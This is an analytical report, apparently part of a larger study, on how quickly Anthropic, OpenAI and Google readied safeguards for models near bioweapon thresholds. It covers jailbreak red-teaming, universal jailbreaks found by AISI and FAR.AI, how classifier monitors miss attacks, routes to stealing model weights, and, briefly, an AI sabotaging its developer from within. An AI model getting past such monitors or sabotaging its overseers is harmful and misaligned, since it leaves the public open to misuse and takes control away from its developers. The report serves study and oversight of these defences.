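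Classifiers also sometimes block legitimate questions, and they need extra computing power for every conversation. Anthropic said it had significantly reduced these false alarms between the research and the finished product, and it called the extra computing "moderate", but its activation report doesn't give figures for either.

The classifiers were one of four layers in the October 2024 plan. By launch, Anthropic had a version of each:

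| Layer in the plan | Version at launch |
|---|---|
| Access controls | Exemptions from some blocks for vetted organisations, which Anthropic continues to monitor |
| Real-time classifiers | Classifiers for prompts and answers, at first only for biological weapons |
| Slower, more thorough monitoring | More powerful classifiers that review conversations afterwards |
| Detection of jailbreaks and rapid response | A bug bounty, hired firms that watch forums and black markets, and retraining of the classifiers |

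The classifiers covered only biological weapons, while the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the safeguard was still incomplete when Anthropic activated it. For the other weapons, Anthropic was still considering whether to extend the classifiers, and it relied mostly on the model's training to refuse and on its older monitoring. Starting with biology was reasonable because the warning had come from biological tasks.

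### Tests before launch

The first large public test took place from 3 to 10 February, three weeks before the warning. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers, in more than 300,000 exchanges, an average of about 900 each. Four teams shared $55,000 for finding universal jailbreaks, near-universal ones or several separate ones.

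Outsiders bypassed an early version of the classifiers within a week, although most who tried did not win a prize. Anthropic then had more than three months to strengthen the classifiers before launch. It would have had less time if it had started testing only after the February warning.

Shortly before launch, Anthropic ran another bug bounty, which tested the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It invited researchers from the 2024 programme and some new ones, and gave them test questions related to the threat. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the programme was to run until 18 May. On 22 May the company moved the participants to a new programme that tested the classifiers on Opus 4.

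Using the older model let Anthropic test the classifiers before Opus 4 was public, but it meant that the outside testers in this programme did not test them with Opus 4 itself. An attacker has to get past the model's own refusals as well as the classifiers, and Opus 4 might refuse differently from the older model. It could also give more useful answers to an attacker who got through.

The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it had "identified effective remediations" for them, which does not necessarily mean it had installed and retested every fix.

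Anthropic aimed to respond to jailbreaks that appear after launch by strengthening its classifiers within "days to weeks", depending on the severity of the threat. In one method, a language model generates many examples that resemble an observed attack, and engineers train a classifier to block them. In the company's research, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against different ones.

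Whether that is fast enough depends on how long an attacker needs. A jailbreak that works for ten days will probably not be enough if making a weapon takes months of repeated help, but it would be far more dangerous if it gave an attacker everything he needed in an afternoon. The repair period also starts only when someone reports the jailbreak to Anthropic or the company finds it. An attacker who keeps a good jailbreak secret may have much longer, so Anthropic needs the slower monitoring and the bounty as well as quick repairs.

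### Securing the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for the ASL-3 Security Standard. It considered six ways an attack could happen, including taking over an employee's laptop, tampering with a supplier's software, breaking into an office and expanding limited access into full access. The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as broad, untargeted attacks by states, but not attacks by states that single out Anthropic.

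Many of the controls were ordinary good practice at security-conscious companies. Two-party control, for example, prevents any employee from accessing the weights alone. Anyone who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Software allowlists let company computers run only approved programs, which stops much simple malware. Anthropic also required extra reviews for some changes to important code, and used Claude to help review routine changes.

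The most unusual measure limits the amount of data that can leave the systems where the weights are stored. It works because weights are very large. Suppose that a model takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, so defenders have much longer to notice it. (These figures are invented.)

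In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. Its public list of planned controls in October 2024 did not mention the limits. Anthropic may have left them out on purpose because the list was only a high-level summary, but a late start would explain why they were still unfinished.

Anthropic devoted 5.2% of its employees to security and related work, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected. This was a substantial expense, but neither the share of staff nor the number of controls shows how hard the weights were to steal, since a thief may need only one weak point. Anthropic listed further work, including removing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements. The standard required plans to audit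 the controls, so Anthropic could declare that it had met the standard before outsiders had checked how well the finished controls worked.

### Coordination inside the company

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised on ASL-3, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, and that the research itself was relatively quick.

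Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and fast, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate questions the classifiers had blocked, or decided who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to get the cloud companies that sell its models to run the same classifiers. The departments responsible for this work had their own managers and priorities, and some of the people involved disagreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of these people.

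This is a good reason to expect long lead times even when the technology already exists. A company can hire more engineers to train a classifier but can do little about a partner that has not yet installed it. A developer will therefore underestimate *b* if it counts only research and engineering days.

Karnofsky is uncertain whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort, though he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. His view of the security work is more mixed. The policy sped it up, but he worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on outgoing data, and neglected many small improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

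He worked on the safeguards and later led the rewrite of the policy behind them, so he is not a neutral witness. His criticisms help justify that rewrite. His account of the coordination is more believable because it credits the old policy with a success he could easily have played down.

### Did Anthropic narrow the standard to fit what was ready?

Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed which of its employees the security standard had to protect against. The change affected a single footnote, and the company called it a minor revision.

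| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Controls against "most insider risk" | Controls against "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and all state-compromised insiders |

Anthropic called the people with this access "sophisticated" insiders, but defined them by their access, not their skill. A reader of Anthropic's version 2.1 would naturally assume that the standard covered an engineer who worked with the weights, had no links to a foreign government and decided to sell a copy. Version 2.2 excluded that engineer, even if he had little skill at theft. The standard still covered a salesperson who had no way of requesting access, but a salesperson is much less likely to succeed in stealing the weights.

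Anthropic gave two reasons. For biological and similar weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. In its view, the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change that risk much. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security was the ability to automate an entry-level AI researcher's work. The company said the danger there generally came from an AI system sabotaging its developer from within, and did not depend on theft.

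Its argument about weapons is partly right. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum is a quicker route to mass misuse than a secret theft of the model's weights. But a single thief can also publish the weights, permanently giving everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic warned in its activation report that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access described in its threat model.

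The argument about AI research is less persuasive. The policy requires a standard against theft at that threshold, which is odd if theft hardly matters there. A rival that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research, possibly with fewer precautions.

The timing suggests that readiness played a part, and Karnofsky's account supports this. He writes that employees disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it should protect the weights against even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic ended up having. Others thought it did not cover such people. Version 2.2 adopted this lower bar, which Karnofsky believes the company probably met even without the limits on outgoing data.

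A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic may have discovered the ambiguity of "most insider risk" only when it prepared to activate ASL-3. It had to write a report arguing that it met the standard, which meant deciding what the phrase covered. The company also had some protection that it no longer promised, because two-party control makes theft harder for the kind of engineer that version 2.2 left out.

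Both explanations are probably true. Writing the report would explain why Anthropic settled the question in May, and the shortage of time would help explain why it chose the easier answer. This does not prove that Anthropic broke version 2.1, which required strong controls but did not specify exactly which employees they had to stop. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and did not yet meet version 2.1's requirements, it should have used the interim measures in its policy. The company did not publish the date of that conclusion or report any such measures.

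The change probably added little to the risk from Opus 4, but it makes the safeguard lag harder to measure. A developer can reduce the build time *b* by building faster or by making the test easier, and the ready date looks the same in both cases. Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by keeping the old wording for the launch, saying which employees it could not yet protect against, and giving a date for closing the gap. It did say it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

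### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Defining the next level early lets a developer know which safeguards to build before it needs them. On the day Opus 4 launched, Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic may have abandoned the promise, because it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4.

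An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised warning-sign evaluations, the tests that would show a model approaching the next level.

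The disagreement is partly about what counts as defining a safety level. Anthropic had published the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards than ASL-3, such as substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It had not published the warning-sign evaluations and had hardly described the ASL-4 safeguards. Version 2.1 said ASL-4 security would have to protect against theft by states, but left the details of the deployment and security standards for a future update.

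The spokesperson who referred to October 2024 also did not mention 31 March 2025, when version 2.1 took effect, 35 days after the Claude 3.7 Sonnet warning and 52 days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's changelog shows that the company stopped promising these evaluations in advance under that version. Anthropic instead committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the old approach would add unnecessary complexity.

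That explanation has some merit, because a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate AI research, and it makes little sense to wait for both. But Anthropic could have dropped the levels and still promised a warning test for each threshold. It chose a weaker commitment when it already expected its next models to need ASL-3.

A reader commenting on a repost of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* offered the technical defence that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so perhaps it had not yet reached ASL-3. This defence might work if the 2023 promise were a contract, but it defeats the promise's purpose, because a company that cannot tell whether it has reached one level has even more reason to prepare for the next.

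Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic cannot simply change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic published the change in the policy document and its marked-up version, but the summary on the website did not mention it.

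On balance, Anthropic withdrew part of its promise before the launch and did not break the version then in force. The missing description of the safeguards is the most serious gap for the safeguard lag. Developers can use warning tests to decide when to hurry, but engineers cannot do much of the work in advance, and so increase *p*, until they know what to build.

### How well the safeguards held

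After the launch, Anthropic continued to pay researchers who found universal jailbreaks in its deployed ASL-3 systems through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The program also tests whether the company's monitoring detects these jailbreaks.

In February 2026, Karnofsky called the protection against jailbreaks a partial success. He also said that Anthropic's published report on the safeguards helped keep them strict. When staff considered a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, somebody often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This pressure is useful because, once customers start to complain, a company may weaken a safeguard through many small exceptions.

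A commenter on Karnofsky's post was much less impressed, and estimated that people could jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort. Making a biological weapon takes far longer. The commenter admitted that they had thought about the question for only about five hours and may have missed progress behind the scenes, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

Even if each jailbreak takes ten hours to develop, the strength of the safeguards depends largely on how quickly Anthropic finds and blocks it. Suppose that an attacker needs the model for the full year that Anthropic assumes in its threshold, and that the company blocks every jailbreak after two weeks. The attacker then needs 26 jailbreaks, or 260 hours of work, and risks getting caught with each new attempt, so the safeguards would be a considerable obstacle. If Anthropic never notices the first jailbreak,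 the attacker needs only ten hours, and the safeguards would be almost no obstacle. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of successful jailbreaks that the monitoring catches.

Anthropic later developed a successor to the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe two-stage classifiers as well as probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. They thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions. These groups had therefore tested the newer system by January 2026, eight months after Anthropic activated the original.

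## OpenAI and Google face the same threshold, February to August 2025

Within eleven weeks of Claude Opus 4's release, OpenAI and Google had each released a model that might significantly help novices make biological weapons. Neither company had established that its model could do this, but both applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI had already been running early versions of its safeguards on weaker models for at least a month.

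### OpenAI's rules of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 rules with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI classifies a model as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model creates a new kind of risk, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

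OpenAI requires security for a High model's weights during development, and safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, it requires all the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It had not yet specified which safeguards would suffice for a Critical model, and its framework requires it to halt further development until it has. Late misuse safeguards would therefore delay the release of a High model, but stop the development of a Critical one.

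The new framework also dropped the promise to test at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI now tests every frontier model it plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. It tests a model earlier in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. OpenAI pointed out that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, so testing at compute intervals might have missed some of them. But a test shortly before release leaves little time to build safeguards. OpenAI partly compensates by promising to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. In the formula for the ready date, this increases *p*, the work already done when the decision comes.

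OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It receives a Capabilities Report with the test results, and a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards prevent it and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient.

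OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints members to one-year terms on the group that judges the safeguards. He or his designate also makes the final decision, and can overrule the group or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and only the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives no numbers, and staff have to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. OpenAI previously reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed.

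Like Anthropic, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### From "on the cusp" to High

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days before ChatGPT agent |
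|---|---|---|
| 25 February | OpenAI publishes the deep research system card | 142 |
| 15 April | The new Preparedness Framework appears | 93 |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini as below High | 92 |
| 18 June | OpenAI announces that it expects upcoming models to reach High in biology | 29 |
| 17 July | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent as High | 0 |

The warnings began with deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the internet in many steps and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published a day after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the tool Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which allowed OpenAI to release it under the old rules. But the card also warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI (2025) recalled this warning in the system card for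 its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini were still below its High threshold, but expected its models to cross it "in the near future" and said it was investing more in safeguards. In its tests, the two models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought it might be an early sign that later models could help novices.

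On 18 June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would probably reach High. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), but OpenAI gave no exact date.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user, 29 days later. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

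The test results were mixed. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than earlier models but lower than the median of 19 PhD scientists. On virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for the agent to help users, especially those with laboratory experience, but its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

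OpenAI based its decision on the possibility that small improvements, each only slight from one recent model to the next, could together take a model across the threshold. This precaution is sensible because a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor may never see an increase large enough to cause concern.

OpenAI released the agent 29 days after the June announcement, but it had started work on the safeguards much earlier. The company said the safeguards drew on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk, so that work must have started at least 223 days before the February warning. Some of that year probably went into research on threats, so the monitors themselves may have taken less time. If OpenAI had needed a full year and had started only on 18 June, it would have finished 336 days after the agent's actual release.

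### Early safeguards on weaker models

By June, before it had a High model, OpenAI had introduced early versions of its whole safeguard system on many models, including o3. Monitors looked for suspicious biological activity, blocked unsafe answers and started automated reviews, and human reviewers stepped in when necessary.

Engineers can learn things from ordinary use that they would probably miss in a laboratory. For example, a hypothetical product might handle 100 million conversations a day, with a monitor that wrongly flags one in 10,000. That error rate looks excellent in a test, but it sends 10,000 harmless conversations a day for review, so the company has to adjust the monitor, hire reviewers or decide which cases people need to see. It is much better to discover this on a model below the threshold, because a dangerous answer that gets through in the meantime is less likely to help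 anyone build a weapon.

OpenAI said these early deployments had helped it "significantly improve the performance of our technical systems" and solve problems in its human review process. It did not publish error rates from before and after the changes or explain what had gone wrong in the reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much time the method saved.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided better evidence that testing safeguards on a weaker model first is useful. It first tested an early version of the safeguards on o3. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Flaws in safeguards can therefore carry over from a weaker model to a stronger one, so testing on the weaker model gives developers a chance to repair them before releasing the stronger one. This finding also makes Anthropic's decision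 to test its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before launching Opus 4 look more reasonable.

A developer still can't do all the safeguard work on a weaker model. ChatGPT agent combined more tools than earlier products, so OpenAI had to monitor what passed between the model and those tools as well as what users wrote and read. Attackers may also behave differently once a more capable model is available.

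### How OpenAI's safeguards performed

Like Anthropic, OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it expected an attacker to need the model repeatedly over weeks or months. It was mainly concerned about novices, but experts consulted on the threat model also worried that the AI could help other experts. OpenAI says it addressed that risk before launch too.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical instructions on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It then added two automated monitors. A fast classifier passes conversations about biology to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the answer is safe to show. This saves computing power because most conversations never reach the slower model.

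The company also scanned conversations for misuse, banned offenders, and could report extreme cases to the police. During two days of the tests, it put the red-teamers' conversations through the same process as real users'. All the active red-teamers were queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

OpenAI measured its monitors by recall, the share of relevant material that a monitor catches, and precision, the share of flagged material that is relevant.

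| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Difficult prompts from biologists | 87.9% safe answers, against 77.9% for o4-mini |
| Training to refuse | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe answers, against 90.5% for o4-mini |
| Topic classifier | Conversations resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

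If both monitors performed this well on the same material and their errors were independent, together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous material. An attacker would then get five dangerous answers in a row past them only about once in 3,500 attempts, even if the model never refused. Recall on ordinary misuse is probably higher, because OpenAI's test material included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the reasoning monitor.

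The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can use the same method for every question, so if it works once it will probably work all five times. Average recall is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined attacker would succeed, so OpenAI needed people to search for universal jailbreaks.

The low precision is also a drawback, because about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged in the difficult test was harmless enough to allow. OpenAI accepted this for higher recall, and was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version of the agent. The programme was unfinished at launch, so some legitimate biologists probably had to work with restrictions that OpenAI did not think they needed.

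### The flaws outsiders found

Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions. In 16 of these, the model's answers exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before launch, the company either fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not publish how many of the 16 submissions it handled each way.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks trying to get past the safeguards and found three partial vulnerabilities that defeated some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on one kind of monitoring. Still, it considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

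AISI had more help than an ordinary attacker because OpenAI let it read the rules the monitors applied and the reasoning behind their decisions. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven universal jailbreaks and would give AISI the updated system for further testing.

OpenAI did not say how long any of these repairs took, which is odd because its own framework lists the time needed to patch a new jailbreak as a possible measure of whether safeguards work. It also gave no dates for the four rounds with AISI. If they filled the 92 days between the release of o3 and the launch of the agent, they averaged about three weeks each.

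The company also tested whether novices could get useful help from the agent. People with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making biological threats, one with ordinary internet resources and the other with the agent as well. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect and did not find one. This is mildly reassuring, but a one-hour quiz is a poor test of how much the agent would help someone working on a weapon for months.

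OpenAI said less about the security of the weights. It listed access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, but did not state that these met its High standard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by the creator of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, made this criticism at the time and added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

The post also noted that OpenAI said nothing about misalignment, the danger that a model causes harm on its own initiative. The framework lists a separate report on misalignment as a potential response once a model reaches High capability in any area. OpenAI was therefore much more open about its protections against misuse than about the other safeguards in its framework.

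### Google's early warning

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model, on 1 August 2025. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets an alert threshold to flag models that may be approaching one. A model reaches the relevant level if it gives someone with few resources significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

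According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most important evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found that it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages, though in Google's tests it did not consistently get through every difficult step.

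Google left open whether Deep Think had reached the critical capability level itself. It said the question needed more detailed study but gave no date for a conclusion. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that the alert meant the model could significantly help attackers with few resources. That describes the critical level, which Google had not confirmed.

The company put these safeguards in place for the release:

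- training and filters to prevent dangerous answers
- limits on how much each person could use the model
- automated monitoring of past conversations, followed by human review of those it flagged
- action against abusive accounts
- red-teaming of the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks.

The monitoring ran after the conversation, so it could use slower and more powerful methods. It could identify someone who kept asking for help over several weeks, but it could not stop a dangerous answer. Google did not publish the recall of its filters or monitors, the number of jailbreaks its testers found, or how long it took to fix them.

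Google said the security of its model weights already met SL2, the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Its framework required SL2 for this critical capability level, so Google would not have needed stronger security if it later found that Deep Think had crossed that level. The uncertainty about whether it had is therefore less worrying, but Google still needed an answer to judge its next models, and the longer it took, the less warning the alert would provide.

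### How much notice the public had

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning about biology | 25 February 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Stronger safeguards active on the released model | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Release | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Days from first warning to release | 142 | 0 |
| Decision on the threshold | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided |

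Neither company reported releasing its model to the public before the stronger safeguards were ready, so there was no known period of exposure to misuse. Neither said when its model first reached the relevant level of ability internally, so outsiders can't calculate the full safeguard lag, which includes any time the release was delayed.

OpenAI gave the public 142 days' more notice than Google did, but that does not mean it was better prepared. Google may have started work long before it said anything in public, and it had a set of safeguards ready on 1 August. With several months' warning, governments and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their own defences, and independent researchers can ask what a developer plans to do. Google issued its warning with the product, too late for any of this to affect the release.

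In August, OpenAI used its safeguards' new status again when it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High in biology. Under its framework, OpenAI can reuse many of the safeguards it built for one High model on the next, so the later model should have a much shorter lead time.

### Who graded the safeguards?

Each company judged its own readiness, which is open to objection because both wanted to release their products. OpenAI's managers appointed the group that reviewed ChatGPT agent, and those managers made the final decision. Google's staff wrote a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards were adequate, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it. Neither company published the full document it relied on.

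OpenAI can reply that outsiders took part and found serious problems. AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, the kind of flaw OpenAI most wanted to prevent, and the company says it fixed them all. FAR.AI reached its own conclusion about the agent's resistance. OpenAI also showed AISI its monitoring rules, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted only endorsements.

This is a good reply to the charge that the tests were superficial, but a less convincing one to the charge that OpenAI graded its own work, because the testers had no power to delay the release. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that the government testers used, and it decided when the fixes were good enough. Under its framework, OpenAI seeks outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

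Outside testers also depend on the developer to keep a suitable version available throughout testing. While SecureBio was assessing the agent's abilities, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning, which lowered some of its scores.

Google has a weaker reply. Outside groups tested Deep Think's capabilities with their own methods, but Google had only interim results when it published the model card. It did not name the groups or say whether outsiders had attacked the finished safeguards. Readers therefore had to trust Google's account of both the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

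To their credit, both companies applied the stronger safeguards without proof that their models needed them. They could have been lenient and declared their models below the threshold. But this decision was easier because the safeguards were ready. A company has a much stronger reason to be lenient when its model is finished before its safeguards, and neither company reported being in that position in the summer of 2025.

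The companies could have made their judgements easier to trust without giving outsiders a veto. OpenAI published a target for its topic classifier, a minimum recall of 95%, but none for the reasoning monitor, which made the harder decision. It could have announced a pass mark for that monitor before the final tests and asked AISI to confirm the seven repairs before launch. Google could also have published its pass marks and waited for the outside groups to finish.

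## How long it takes to secure model weights, 2024 to 2026

Security usually takes longer to prepare than protection against misuse. A developer can switch on a misuse classifier for a single model, but most security safeguards consist of buildings, computer chips, vetted staff and rules for daily research, which all of the developer's models share. Some also depend on chip makers, builders or governments that have their own schedules.

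Security for model weights also has to be ready earlier, often before anyone has tested what the finished model can do. During a long training run, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model that let them resume after a failure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A thief needs only one good copy, so developers have to protect the weights everywhere they are held.

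### RAND's attackers and security levels

Security level 2 (SL2), which Google said its weights met, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how to protect weights from increasingly capable thieves. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, and defines a security level for each class. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists.

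| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
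| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by leading states. SL4 should stop most of their standard operations, which RAND estimates the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the handful of targets that matter most to these states.

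RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights. Seven involve physical access, from slipping past door controls to a military takeover. Five rely on people, through means such as bribery, extortion or a job candidate trained by a spy agency. Another five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Some of the methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

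Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed the matching safeguards at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have done nothing about those routes.

Spending more on one route does not make up for neglecting another. If engineers can close 37 of the routes within a year but need five years for the last, the build time (*b* in the first section's formula) is five years, even if they work on all the routes at once.

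### Where the five-year figure comes from

In the summary of its report, RAND (2024) named eight urgent priorities:

- write a security plan that focuses on theft of the weights
- move all copies to a few monitored systems
- let fewer people access the weights
- make the software that handles the weights harder to copy from
- set up a programme against insider threats
- add several layers of defence
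- hire outsiders to attempt realistic attacks
- adopt confidential computing, which protects data inside the hardware while a computer works on it.

RAND considered most of these measures feasible within about a year for a company that made them a priority. It expected confidential computing to be harder than the rest.

In the same summary, RAND wrote that developing and installing the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND offered the five-year figure only as an example, with no calculation or breakdown by measure. The figure does not apply to SL3 or SL4, which are meant for weaker or less determined attacks. In the report's conclusion, RAND said only that some of the work for SL5 might take years.

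There were good reasons to expect SL5 to take a long time. In 2024, RAND considered it "currently not possible" and thought that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND left out measures that required new research or might prove infeasible, but several of those it included did not yet exist as products, so no developer could buy SL5 at any price.

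RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before investing in the next, but it advises a developer that must reach several levels within a few years to start the slow measures for the higher levels immediately. For example, if SL3 took one year, SL4 two and SL5 five (invented figures), a developer would need eight years to build them in turn but might need only five if it worked on all three at once.

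### The draft standard of 2026

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to identify those slow measures. Its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its other planned work includes a roadmap and prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

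*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft containing 43 controls, written as additions to a catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. It covers only measures that take years of planning, so it leaves out most of what SL5 requires.

| Subject | Controls | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and purchasing | 14 | Chip design, checks on suppliers and their subcontractors |
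| Networks, encryption and separation | 11 | New network layouts, chips that can shut out the computer around them |
| Integrity of software and data | 5 | Chips that reject unapproved code, research on malicious data |
| Access and flow of information | 4 | Screening of all outside data, approval by two people |
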